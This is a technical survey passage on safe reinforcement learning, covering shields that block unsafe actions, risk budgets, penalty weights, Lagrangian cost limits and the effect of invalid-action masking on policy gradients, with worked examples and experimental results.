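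A shield that misses some unsafe actions doesn't prevent the learner from converging. If failure brings a reward, the learner may learn to fail, as the Road Runner agent of Saunders and colleagues did, and more training makes it fail more reliably. If failure brings no reward, the learner learns to avoid it without the shield's help, and the shield's misses matter mainly early in training.

Some shields are deliberately designed to block too much rather than too little. Shperberg and colleagues suggest storing known catastrophic actions in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that always recognizes a stored entry but occasionally matches one that was never added. A shield that uses it would block every recorded mistake, but sometimes a safe action too. This may not matter, but if the safe action is the only way to the goal, the learner can never get there.

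### Shields that change during training

When a shield changes, the learner's value estimates still reflect what the old shield allowed. Suppose a short route to the goal is worth 10 and a long one is worth 6. If the shield blocks the short route at first and permits it later, the agent keeps taking the long route until it happens to explore the short one. If the shield permits the short route at first and blocks it later, performance drops immediately because the agent has hardly practised the long route. Its values for all the states leading up to the point where the routes split are also too high.

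Neither change necessarily prevents convergence. Q-learning converges from any initial table, so the usual argument applies from the last change onwards, provided the learning rate is still large enough for the agent to correct its estimates in a reasonable time. Whether the agent reaches the best safe policy then depends on whether the shield stops changing and whether it ends up allowing the right actions.

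If someone labels each catastrophic action correctly, the tabular shield of Shperberg and colleagues never blocks a safe action, so the best safe policy remains available throughout. The shield also eventually stops changing, because its table of past mistakes starts empty, can only grow and has a limited number of possible entries. However, it only prevents repeated mistakes, so the agent may still make every possible mistake once.

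An update of this kind removes an action that the agent should not take anyway. Shperberg and colleagues tested the method in a grid world where hidden lava covers some cells in some episodes. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, and stepping into lava lost 1,000. Over five runs, PPO with the table quickly converged to an optimal policy, while PPO without it mostly learned not to move. The size of the penalty probably contributed to this difference, since an agent that keeps stepping into lava would score higher by standing still. Ten agents that shared one table converged about ten times faster than ten agents with separate tables.

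### Estimating the danger before training

A designer can keep the shield from changing during learning by collecting data first and then fixing the shield. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* samples every state-action pair from a simulator and computes a range for each transition probability. The shield then assumes the worst probabilities within those ranges.

This shield allows some risk and tracks it as a budget. When the agent acts, it also decides how to divide the remaining budget among the possible next states. The shield checks that the expected budget after the step does not exceed the current budget under the worst-case probabilities. Because the budget is part of the shield's state, the learner has to observe it.

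Dividing the budget in advance avoids the problem in Heck and colleagues' two-room example, where the agent may take the fatal action in one room but not in both. The agent can assign a budget of 1 to the first room and 0 to the second, which averages to the limit of 0.5. This settles which actions the shield will allow in each room before the agent enters either.

With high confidence, every policy that the shield permits meets the safety requirement. The paper also limits how much return the learner can lose compared with the best safe policy. If total returns lie between $-B$ and $B$, and the shield's risk calculation is exact for the estimated ranges, the loss is at most

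$$2B \cdot \frac{\eta H}{\kappa + \eta H}$$

Here $\eta$ is the largest error in the estimated transition probabilities, $H$ is an upper bound on the expected number of steps until the agent either fails or is permanently safe, and $\kappa$ is the margin by which some policy can exceed the safety requirement. If $\eta H$ is a ninth of $\kappa$, the loss is at most $0.2B$. More samples reduce $\eta$ and bring the bound on the loss towards zero. But the paper's general formula for $H$ grows exponentially with the number of states, so in a large environment the bound on the loss may be too loose to be useful.

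In the experiments, the researchers took between 10 and 20,000 samples of each state-action pair. The learner's reward rose with the number of samples and came close to its reward with a shield built from the true probabilities. Shields built from single best estimates often led to higher reward when data was limited, but they frequently violated the safety requirement. The researchers checked safety on only 15 episodes per configuration, too few to measure small probabilities of failure. They also used a heuristic to divide the risk budget, so the learner may have missed the best division.

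### Learning the cost of staying safe

Without a simulator that can start from any state, the agent has to learn about danger while it acts. In *PROSH*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) train a second value function, the backup critic, alongside the usual one. It estimates the lowest expected cost the agent can still achieve after each action, and a backup policy learns to take the action with the lowest estimate. The shield limits the expected total cost of an episode but does not rule out failure.

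ProSh also gives the agent a risk budget, but its shield adjusts the probabilities of actions instead of blocking actions. Suppose the remaining budget is 10, the agent proposes an action with an estimated cost of 20, and the backup action has a cost of 0. Ignoring discounting, the shield executes the proposed action with probability 0.5 and the backup action otherwise, which reduces the expected cost to 10.

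The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the backup critic. If its largest error is $\Delta$, costs have a discount factor of $\gamma_c$ and the initial budget is $x_0$ (and not below the estimated minimum cost), the expected total cost is at most

$$x_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c}$$

With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, an error of 0.05 can add as much as 10 to the expected cost. In the four of six test tasks with a limit of 10, this could bring the cost to twice the limit. The algorithm can compensate by starting with a smaller budget, but nobody knows the error exactly during training.

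Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that a shielded policy can match the best policy within the cost limit, but their proof covers only deterministic environments and holds only as the critic's error goes to zero. When outcomes are random, the shielded policy can earn less, as in the two-room example. ProSh gives every possible next state the same amount of budget beyond its minimum cost, so each room receives 0.5. If the fatal action earns a reward only in the first room, the best policy always takes it there and never in the second. The ProSh agent can take it only half the time in the first room, so it earns half as much. The researchers suggest learning where risk is most worth taking.

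The critic changes with every training update, so the shield changes gradually instead of in occasional jumps. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do not separately measure how these changes affect reward. Over three runs per task, ProSh stayed within the cost limit on four of the six tasks, although on two of these only after a few steps. On the remaining two tasks, its average cost was below the limit, but the variation between runs extended above it. ProSh also earned less reward on those two tasks than two methods that violated the limit more often.

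### When caution prevents learning

The adaptive shield of Brorholt and colleagues estimates transition probabilities from the agent's experience. The estimates approach the true values if the agent observes every transition often enough, but a cautious shield can prevent those observations by blocking untried actions.

The interval formula from *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows how much data such a shield would need. Suppose an action is perfectly safe, but the shield doesn't know this and permits only actions whose risk is below 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. After $n$ tries without a failure, the upper end of the range is

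$$1 - 0.025^{1/n}$$

This falls below 0.05 only after 72 tries, and a cautious shield won't permit even the first.

Brorholt and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a task where an ant must get around a predator. In one run of 10,000 episodes, an agent whose shield used single best estimates almost never left the area around the start. Agents whose shields used ranges reached the goal, but along narrow paths.

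Their first remedy is to have the agent pick at random from all actions, including those the shield would block, in 5 per cent of steps. If there are four actions, it tries any particular one this way in 1.25 per cent of its visits to a state, so 72 tries take about 5,760 visits. When the researchers restricted random exploration to permitted actions, the agent missed better routes in the predator task and near the gravity well. The remedy's drawback is that training is no longer fully shielded.

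The second remedy is an optimistic shield, which uses the lower end of the range. With the same formula and limit, the shield would still permit an action that always causes a failure after it had failed once, because the lower end would be only 0.025. After a second failure, the lower end would rise to 0.158 and the shield would block the action. An optimistic shield therefore loses fewer opportunities but allows more accidents.

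Updating the shield more often doesn't reliably help. The table shows the average reward of the final policy and, in brackets, the share of its episodes that were unsafe. The sinkholes task has several goals among holes that the agent must avoid.

| Episodes between updates | Predator | Sinkholes | Gravity well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −10.74 (9.7%) | 78.71 (5.4%) | −2.32 (0.0%) |
| 500 | −10.46 (11.0%) | 84.78 (4.1%) | 2.95 (1.9%) |
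| 1,000 | 5.27 (4.5%) | 57.05 (3.6%) | 8.27 (3.9%) |
| 2,000 | 6.06 (4.0%) | 57.93 (3.6%) | 12.92 (8.2%) |

Frequent updates led to a less rewarding and less safe policy in the predator task, but to more reward in the sinkholes task. This may be because an early update is based on little data and keeps the agent on whichever route it found first, good or bad.

The table of Shperberg and colleagues avoids this trap by permitting every action at first, and robust shielding avoids it by sampling every action in a simulator. ProSh reduces the problem because the agent still has some chance of executing an action whose estimated cost is too high while there is budget to spare. The backup policy also takes over partway through some training episodes, which provides data on how low the cost of returning to safety can be. Neither feature guarantees that the agent will visit every region whose cost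 the critic overestimates.

A learned shield can also have too little data about dangerous situations, because a successful agent rarely gets near them. *FAITH* (2026) trains a shield and a task policy together and keeps old records of unsafe and nearly unsafe steps. The shield continues to train on these records, so it is less likely to forget which situations are dangerous as the agent's behaviour changes.

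### Expanding the safe set step by step

An agent can test the edge of the region it knows to be safe instead of exploring outside the shield. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) assumes that safety can change only by a limited amount between neighbouring states. For example, if a robot can climb slopes of up to 20 degrees and the slope changes by at most 5 degrees per metre, a measurement of 10 degrees shows that the next 2 metres are safe. The method keeps a pessimistic and an optimistic estimate of the safe set, and exploration could still help where the two differ.

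*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) points out that an agent that only pursues reward within its current safe set may never find the best policy, so its method deliberately enlarges that set. The agent can try riskier behaviour in a learned model of the environment, but in the real environment a cautious existing policy takes over whenever the agent's expected safety cost might exceed its limit.

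Each enlargement of the safe set needs its own check, because a region may look safe by chance in the data used to propose it. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) therefore uses one set of data to propose a larger safe set and separate data to certify it before the shield changes.

Even careful expansion cannot always reach the best safe policy. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) notes that some safe policies may be disconnected from those the agent already knows, so the agent could discover them only by trying policies that might be unsafe. For example, a robot's best route may cross a sound bridge that the robot can test only by driving onto it. A shield that blocks every action that might be unsafe will keep the robot on its own side of the river, however long it trains there.

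## When safety and reward agree and when they conflict

Even with a perfect shield, an agent can do no better than the best safe policy. Whether an unsafe policy would earn more reward depends on how much reward the blocked actions bring.

### One example, three cases

Suppose an agent has to cross a ravine. A safe path over a bridge pays 10 points on the tenth step, which is worth $10 \times 0.95^9 \approx 6.30$ at the start if the discount factor is 0.95. The agent can also jump. With probability 0.9 it lands on the other side and receives 10 points at once, and otherwise it falls and loses $C$ points. The jump is therefore worth

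$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1\,C = 9 - 0.1\,C$$

This equals the value of the path when $C$ is about 27. What a shield that blocks the jump does to the best attainable return depends on $C$:

- If a fall costs 100 points, the jump is worth −1. A fully trained agent would take the path anyway, so the best return stays the same.
- If a fall costs 27 points, the jump and the path are worth about the same. Blocking the jump prevents falls but hardly affects the return.
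- If a fall costs 10 points, the jump is worth 8, and blocking it lowers the best return by 1.70.

In the driving tasks of Oh and colleagues, safety and reward agree strongly on Circle, where a car that hits the wall loses the rest of its reward, and weakly on Goal, where the shortest route often avoids the obstacles anyway.

The middle case is easy to overlook because the shielded and unshielded agents earn the same reward. But the unshielded agent is indifferent between the path and the jump, so it has no reason to stop jumping, however long it trains. If it chooses between them at random, it falls in 5 per cent of its episodes. If the path were slightly longer, it would jump every time.

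Which route is better also depends on the discount factor. At 0.99, the path is worth 9.14, which is more than the jump is worth even with no penalty for falling. At 0.9, the path is worth 3.87, and the jump is better unless the penalty for falling is more than 51 points.

Safety and reward often conflict to some degree in tasks that penalise each step. In Pranger and Könighofer's test with a patrolling adversary, a shortcut that saves ten steps adds 0.1 points, while getting caught instead of reaching the goal lowers the score by 2. Ignoring discounting, the shortcut would raise the expected score whenever the risk of capture was below 5 per cent, but the shield allowed no risk. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) gives the example of a car that is rewarded only for arriving with enough fuel and whose safety constraint covers only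 collisions. The car may then accept a small risk of a collision to avoid a detour that uses a lot of fuel.

### How large the conflict can be

Brorholt and colleagues varied how many steps ahead their shield checks for danger. Checking further ahead generally makes a shield stricter. The table shows the average reward of the final policy, without penalties, and the share of unsafe episodes in brackets.

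| Steps ahead | Sinkholes | Gravity well |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 48.50 (3.3%) | 24.61 (47.1%) |
| 25 | 56.31 (3.7%) | 22.16 (21.5%) |
| 50 | 57.12 (3.4%) | 19.36 (13.2%) |
| 100 | 57.05 (3.7%) | 8.27 (4.0%) |
| 200 | 57.18 (3.6%) | 1.24 (1.5%) |

In the sinkholes task, the stricter shields did not reduce the reward. Falling into a hole usually sends the agent back to the start, so an agent trained only to maximize reward should avoid the holes too. Near the gravity well, the later checkpoints are riskier to visit, and each increase in the horizon lowered both the risk and the reward.

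Near the gravity well, the agent earned a reward of 30.35 without a shield and 19.86 with a shield that used the true probabilities, so safety accounts for roughly 10 points of the lost reward. The further drop to 8.27 in the table, at about the same risk, comes from the shield's poor estimates.

In the task with two roads, the risky road earned 9.57 and the safe one 5.12. The unshielded agent chose the risky road despite a strong penalty for failures, which Brorholt and colleagues attribute to the more frequent positive rewards. Discounting may also have contributed. If the risk is the same at every step, a 40.1 per cent chance of failure over 100 steps is about 0.5 per cent per step. Most failures then happen so late that, with the study's discount factor of 0.9, their penalty is very small when viewed from the start of the road. The expected discounted penalty there is only about 5 per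 cent of the full penalty, although 40 per cent of the episodes fail.

### Is the lost reward a bias?

Suppose the agent is a cheap drone, and $C = 10$, the price of a new one in points, covers the full cost of a fall. Blocking the jump then loses 1.70 points per episode by the designer's own standard, so it makes sense to call that a bias. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) favour putting safety into the reward in this way in *ROSARL*. They appeal to the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. They argue that researchers should look for a better reward function instead of adding a cost function and a limit. On this view, if a shield blocks an action that would increase the expected total reward, either the shield or the reward is wrong.

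Oh and colleagues take the opposite view for systems in which a failure would be catastrophic. They compare a shielded agent only with the best safe policy, so the 1.70 points that an agent could earn by risking a fall don't count as a loss. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) also argues that reward alone is often not enough to keep an agent from harmful behaviour, and that constraints are a more natural way to state safety requirements.

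One way to decide between the two views in a particular case is to calculate how large the penalty for a fall must be to justify the shield. Blocking the jump is justified only if the penalty is at least 27 points. If the designer thinks the right penalty is 10, the shield is too strict. But if the designer would refuse to accept one fall in ten attempts for an extra 1.70 points, then 10 was too low, and the constraint is meant to give up those points.

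No finite penalty for falling is equivalent to a rule against any risk of falling. Even if the penalty were 1,000 points, the jump would still be better than the path if the probability of falling were below 0.37 per cent. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains this in terms of the conditions that preferences must meet for a reward function to represent them. One condition is continuity, which requires that if a designer prefers a quick crossing to a slow one, and a slow crossing to a fall, some gamble between a quick crossing and a fall is exactly as good as the slow crossing. A designer who rejects every risk of a fall violates this condition, because they prefer the slow crossing to any such gamble.

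A limit on expected cost can violate another of these conditions, independence, which requires that a preference between two options stay the same when both are mixed with the same alternative. Suppose the designer wants the highest return with at most a 5 per cent chance of a fall. The jump breaks that limit, so the designer prefers the path. Now suppose a coin toss decides between the jump and the path. This gives a 5 per cent chance of a fall, which the limit allows, and a higher return than always taking the path. The designer therefore prefers the coin toss to the path, even though mixing the path with itself in the same way would still give the path.

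These results show that a single reward cannot express every safety rule, but they don't show that the rules are sensible. For example, someone who refused every risk of an accident could never drive to work. Shields with a risk threshold don't fit either view well, because they accept some risk without weighing it against the reward. A threshold of 0.05 blocks the jump even if landing it earns 1,000 points, but permits a 4 per cent risk of falling for a gain of one point.

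### Why a small risk did best in the wind

Safety and reward both agreed and conflicted in the wind experiment in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. With a risk threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, the shield kept the drone slightly further from the buildings, and the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield. A threshold of 0 sent the drone all the way around the buildings, and it learned more slowly and earned less than with a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05.

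A third way across the ravine shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent can also walk to a narrower spot and jump there, which takes three steps in total and fails only 2 per cent of the time. If a fall costs 10 points, this careful jump is worth

$$0.95^2 \times (0.98 \times 10 - 0.02 \times 10) \approx 8.66$$

The ordinary jump is worth 8 and the path 6.30. A shield with a threshold of 0.05 blocks only the ordinary jump, so the careful jump, which is the best option, remains available. A threshold of 0 blocks both jumps and leaves only the path. An unshielded agent could also choose the careful jump, but it may settle on the ordinary one, which is easier to discover because its reward is immediate.

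The moderate shields worked the same way in the wind. According to the article, they removed the riskiest routes from the drone's search but left it most of its flexibility. This did not lower the best return, because the riskiest routes had lower returns than slightly wider ones, which only the strictest shield blocked.

A moderate threshold is not always best. In the ravine, the careful jump is best only if the penalty for a fall is between about 2 and 141 points. With a smaller penalty, the ordinary jump is better, and with a larger one, the path is better. The experiment also used only one map, and it ran the learning algorithm with default settings, so a better-tuned agent might have found the wider route without a shield.

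### What an agent can learn from danger

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also acknowledges that blocking can slow learning, because exploring unsafe states can help an agent generalise and understand its task. For instance, a car that has skidded in a simulator has data on how its tyres behave near the limit of their grip, which might help it take corners at safe speeds. The article reports no experiment that measures this benefit.

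According to the article, a restrictive shield can also prevent the exploration needed to find the best policy. Suppose the shield's model estimates a 10 per cent risk of falling during the jump, but the true risk is 1 per cent. If the agent loses 10 points for a fall, the jump is worth 9.8 points, 3.5 more than the path, but an agent that never jumps can't discover this. If the model were right, testing the jump 30 times would cause an average of three falls. Those falls would do almost no damage in a simulator, but they could break three real robots.

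Brorholt and colleagues found that agents missed better routes when they could explore only permitted actions, which is some evidence that trying unsafe actions is useful. However, the agents' shields were also learning the risks. The result shows that unsafe exploration can improve a shield's estimates, but not that it helps an agent whose shield's estimates are already accurate.

An agent can have accidents without learning which states are dangerous. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) compared two deep Q-learning agents on Island Navigation, a small grid world surrounded by water. One agent also received the distance to the nearest water. Accidents led the other agent to assign low values to all states, and it failed to distinguish the risky ones from the rest.

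If some exposure to danger is useful, the designer has to decide when to allow it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests tightening the shield when the agent's new behaviour approaches unsafe regions and gradually relaxing it as the agent improves. Brorholt and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite for future work, starting with an optimistic shield and making it stricter over time. Their shield has to learn the risks, and early exploration provides data it needs. A shield built from an accurate model gains nothing from early accidents, which are more likely while the agent is inexperienced.

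### Penalties under the same conflict

An agent trained with a penalty or a cost limit faces the same choice between the jump and the path. The table shows what a fully trained agent would do, assuming that a fall subtracts 10 points. The returns exclude any extra penalty.

| Method | Behaviour | Return | Risk of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | Always jumps | 8.00 | 10% |
| Extra penalty below 17 | Always jumps | 8.00 | 10% |
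| Extra penalty above 17 | Always takes the path | 6.30 | 0% |
| Limit of 5% on falls | Jumps half the time | 7.15 | 5% |
| Shield that blocks the jump | Always takes the path | 6.30 | 0% |

A large enough penalty leads to the same final behaviour as the shield, although the agent may have to fall during training to learn about it. It is hard to know how large the penalty must be. An extra penalty of 16 does not change the final policy, while one of 18 eliminates the jump. The required size also depends on the risk. If the jump failed only 1 per cent of the time, the total penalty for a fall would have to be about 360 points, instead of 27, before the agent preferred the path.

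For environments without randomness, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a penalty that is always sufficient. They assume that an agent that fails stays in the failure state forever and loses $P$ points at every step. If a failure follows an unsafe action within at most $H$ steps, and ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, then every safe action is better than every unsafe one when

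$$P > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}$$

In the worst case, the agent collects the highest reward for $H$ steps before it fails, and discounting shrinks the penalty over those steps. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the losses after a failure must total about 10.6 points if $H = 10$ and 173 points if $H = 100$.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues allow for randomness but consider only tasks without discounting in which a failure ends the episode. Their penalty is proportional to $D/K$, where $D$ is the longest time that any policy is expected to take to finish an episode and $K$ measures how strongly the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. A long task, or one in which the agent has little control over the outcome, therefore needs a larger penalty. An agent with a sufficiently rewarding goal will avoid an unrewarding failure without any penalty,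 so their claim that any smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe, whatever the task's rewards, can't be true in general. The formula is better understood as a guard against the worst case.

Their algorithm estimates the penalty during training from the gap between the lowest and highest values the agent has encountered. In a grid world with lava, they compared it with fixed penalties of 0 to 5 points. Small penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones to slow learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. They then trained a simulated robot to reach a goal without colliding with obstacles. The learned penalty greatly reduced the failure rate compared with three other methods, but the robot also earned less reward.

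Other measurements also show that the choice of penalty weight matters. *HASARD* (2025), a set of test tasks for agents that learn from images, tried four weights between 0.1 and 2. The results varied widely, and a lower safety cost generally meant less reward. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested weights from 0.3 to 1,000 in five tasks. The largest weight that kept the return above 75 per cent of its unpenalised level was 1 in one task, 10 in two and 30 in the other two, so a weight that suits one task may be far too high for another.

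### Limits on expected cost

The designer can set an acceptable amount of harm as a limit on expected cost, and the algorithm then searches for a penalty that keeps the policy within that limit. Many algorithms do this with a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable penalty weight $\lambda$. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that $\lambda$ grows when the policy exceeds the limit, which strengthens the penalty for unsafe behaviour.

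In the ravine, the best policy under a 5 per cent limit jumps half the time, but no fixed penalty reliably produces this policy. With a penalty below 17 the agent always jumps, above 17 it never does, and at exactly 17 every mixture of the two is equally good. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, makes the general point that even with the right multiplier, maximising the combined reward may yield a policy that does not solve the original problem.

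The post also shows that the best policy can depend on where episodes start. Suppose half of all episodes begin on the far side of the ravine, where the agent doesn't have to cross. The agent can then jump in the other half and still fall in only 5 per cent of all episodes. This meets the limit, but anyone who rides with the agent across the ravine faces a 10 per cent risk. A shield that blocks the jump applies the same rule in every episode.

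Adjusting the multiplier during training causes further problems. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0 and each update changes it by ten times the difference between the current risk and the limit. While the agent jumps, the risk is 10 per cent, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.5 per update and takes 34 updates to reach 17. The agent exceeds the limit throughout. Once $\lambda$ passes 17, the agent stops jumping, $\lambda$ falls and the agent starts jumping again.

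Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe such oscillations and overshooting as a weakness of the standard method. They add terms that respond to the violation's current size and trend, which dampens the swings. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out another source of delay. For a fixed policy, the ideal multiplier is zero while the average cost is within the limit, so the penalty begins only after a violation, and late cost estimates delay it further. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) found that two common methods of this kind were sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate, which controls how fast the penalty adjusts. A poorly chosen rate often made training unstable or worsened the balance between safety and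 reward.

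## Masking unsafe actions and its effect on the gradient

Masking needs no penalty weight because the agent cannot choose an unsafe action. But removing some actions raises the probabilities of the others, and the learning update has to use the new probabilities. A program that samples actions with the mask but updates without it can learn slowly or, with continuous actions, fail to learn.

### How a mask enters the policy

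A policy network usually scores each action, and a function called softmax turns the scores $z_a(s)$ into probabilities. To mask an action, the program replaces its score with a very large negative number, such as $-10^8$, before the softmax. The action's probability becomes practically zero, and the remaining probabilities grow until they add up to 1:

$$\pi'(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a(s)}}{\sum_{b \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} e^{z_b(s)}} \quad \text{for } a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

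Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, work through an example with four actions, $a_0$ to $a_3$. Each has a score of 1 and therefore a probability of 0.25. The episode ends after one action, and every action earns a reward of 1. Suppose the agent takes $a_0$. REINFORCE then moves the scores along the gradient of $\log \pi(a_0\mid s)$, multiplied by the return of 1. For the action taken, the derivative is 1 minus its probability, and for every other action it is minus that action's probability. The gradient is therefore

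$$[0.75,\ -0.25,\ -0.25,\ -0.25]$$

Now suppose the mask blocks $a_2$. The other three actions have a probability of 1/3 each, and if the agent again takes $a_0$, the gradient is

$$[0.67,\ -0.33,\ 0,\ -0.33]$$

The entry for $a_2$ is 0 because masking replaces its score with a constant, so changing the score no longer affects any probability.

If the mask blocks every action in a state, every action gets the same large negative score, so the softmax makes them equally probable. The agent then picks an unsafe action at random, and the program reports no error. An exact shield prevents this within the safe set by always leaving a safe action available, but a learned shield may not.

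### Why this is a true policy gradient

Huang and Ontañón prove that the masked update follows the gradient of the masked policy's expected return. The policy gradient theorem holds for any policy whose probabilities are differentiable functions of its parameters. In each state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations and the softmax are differentiable, so the theorem applies to the masked policy $\pi'$.

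The argument holds even if the mask differs from state to state, but the mask must not depend on the network's parameters. For example, if the program blocked actions that the network rated as improbable, a tiny change in the parameters could make an action's score jump to $-10^8$, and the policy would not be differentiable at that point.

The proof shows that the gradient is unbiased for the masked policy, but it is generally not the gradient for the same network without a mask. If $a_2$ earned 5 points instead of 1, the masked gradient would be the same, although an unmasked agent should learn to take $a_2$ every time. The proof also doesn't show that masking speeds up learning. Zabounidis and colleagues make this point about earlier theory, and they try to explain why unmasked training does worse with their suppression theorem.

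### Sampling with the mask but updating without it

A common mistake is to choose actions from $\pi'$ but compute the update from the original probabilities $\pi$. Huang and Ontañón call this "naive invalid action masking". In their example, the agent would never take $a_2$, but the program would still use the first of the two gradients.

All the actions in the example earn the same reward, so on average the scores should not change. With the correct gradient, the updates for $a_0$, $a_1$ and $a_3$ cancel out. With the mistaken gradient, the updates for the four actions average $[0.08,\ 0.08,\ -0.25,\ 0.08]$, so the score of $a_2$ keeps falling even though the agent has learned nothing about that action.

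The error has a simple general form. Let $Z(s)$ be the total probability that the unmasked policy gives to the permitted actions, which is 0.75 in the example. Then $\log \pi(a\mid s) = \log \pi'(a\mid s) + \log Z(s)$ for every permitted action. If $\hat A$ is the return minus the baseline, the average mistaken update in a state is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}\big[\hat A\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}\big[\hat A\,\nabla\log\pi'(a\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}\big[\hat A\big]\,\nabla\log Z(s)$$

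The first term on the right is the correct update. When $\hat A$ is positive on average, the second term raises the scores of the permitted actions, especially the most probable one, so the agent may settle on that action too early. With an exact baseline, $\hat A$ averages zero and so does the second term, which may be why the mistake is sometimes almost harmless. In practice the baseline is an estimate, and even with an exact one, individual updates are still noisier.

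PPO can also go wrong if the mask is applied inconsistently. It limits how far the policy moves by using the ratio of an action's new probability to its probability when the agent took it. If the program stores the masked probability of 1/3 and later compares it with the unmasked 1/4, the ratio is 0.75, although the policy hasn't changed. With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, PPO then ignores the step if the action turned out worse than average, because a ratio below 0.8 normally means that the action has already become rarer.

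The same problem arises in training large language models, where the policy chooses the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers often remove the least probable tokens before sampling, to improve quality rather than safety. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on the model of that name, reports that removing them only during sampling gives the old and new policies different sets of actions, which makes training unstable. To address this, the developers store the mask used for each token and apply it again in the update. Storing the mask also keeps it constant while the parameters change, as the proof requires.

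### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón compared the methods in µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent earned 1 point for harvesting a resource and another for bringing it back to base, and a game lasted at most 200 steps. At every step, the agent chose the map cell whose unit should act. It usually had only two units, so a random choice of cell was valid one time in 8 on the smallest map and one time in 288 on the largest. The mask covered this choice and the choice of attack target, but the agent could still make other invalid moves.

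All agents trained with PPO for 500,000 steps, with four random seeds per method. Unmasked agents received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid action. The table shows the average final return and, in brackets, the share of training needed to reach an average return of 40. The penalty of 0.01 did best or tied for best on every map.

| Map | Mask | Mask in sampling only | Penalty of 0.01 |
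|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.00 (9%) | 59.61 (12%) | 40.00 (14%) |
| 10×10 | 40.00 (11%) | 40.00 (14%) | 0.50 (never) |
| 16×16 | 40.00 (11%) | 40.00 (31%) | 1.00 (never) |
| 24×24 | 40.00 (18%) | 38.50 (49%) | 0.50 (never) |

The masked agents earned their first reward within about 400 steps on every map. Difficulty finding a first reward can't be the whole reason the agents with a penalty did worse, although Huang and Ontañón stress that these agents sometimes struggled to find even one. On the 16×16 map, the agents with a penalty of 0.01 found a reward after 0.44 per cent of training, or about 2,200 steps, but still ended with a return of 1. By the end of training, they almost never selected an invalid unit. They had learned to avoid the penalty without learning to harvest, perhaps because telling a unit to do nothing is a valid action. With the largest penalty, the agents earned nothing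 even on the smallest map.

The mistaken update reached a return of 59.61 on the 4×4 map because those agents learned to cross the map and harvest additional resources on the other side, so 40 was not the highest possible return. The result is hard to interpret with only four seeds. The policy changed much more between updates than with correct masking, which may have led the agents to the extra resources by accident. On the larger maps, the mistaken update had no such benefit, and the delay grew with the size of the map.

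The µRTS experiment is less informative about unsafe actions. An invalid command in µRTS only wastes a step, and on the largest map more than 99 per cent of possible unit choices were invalid. Few safety shields block such a large share of actions. In the drone experiments by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, a well-chosen penalty closed most of the gap in final return.

A follow-up study, *Gym-μRTS* (Huang, Ontañón and colleagues, 2021), trained agents to play the whole game, including combat. On the map used, a single unit had about 50 million possible commands, most of them invalid. The study found it essential both to mask invalid commands and to split each command into several smaller choices. After about 60 hours of training on one machine, the best agent could defeat every competition program it was tested against on that map.

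A game's rules specify the mask, but in other settings computing it can take a long time. An engineer, for instance, may need a long simulation to find out whether a change to a building's design is permissible. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) studies agents that must discover the mask. It assumes that a linear function of $d$ known features determines whether an action is valid, and that each attempt reveals the function's exact value. Under these assumptions, an agent that avoids every mistake it could have predicted makes at most $d$ mistakes. If every state-action pair has its own feature, this limit is the same as the one for the table of past mistakes kept by Shperberg and colleagues.

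The agent can also choose where to make its mistakes. In an example adapted from Reboul and colleagues, an episode lasts 100 steps and starts in front of a row of doors. One door leads to a reward of 1 per step, most end the episode, and a few lead to a corridor that gives almost as much reward and ends at copies of the same doors. A wrong guess at the start loses 100 points, while testing a copy at the end of the corridor loses at most 2. An algorithm that treats every untried door as if it were the best one never uses the corridor, because each untried door might yield 100 points and the corridor yields at most 99. Reboul and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm that plans its exploration.

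### Masking in Q-learning

Q-learning has no action probabilities to renormalise, but the mask has to appear in several places. As Krasowski and colleagues describe for deep Q-networks, the agent must choose only safe actions both when it explores and when it picks the highest-valued action. The update must also take its maximum over the safe actions in the next state:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\eta)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \eta\,\Big(r + \gamma \max_{b \in A_{\text{safe}}(s')} Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)\Big)$$

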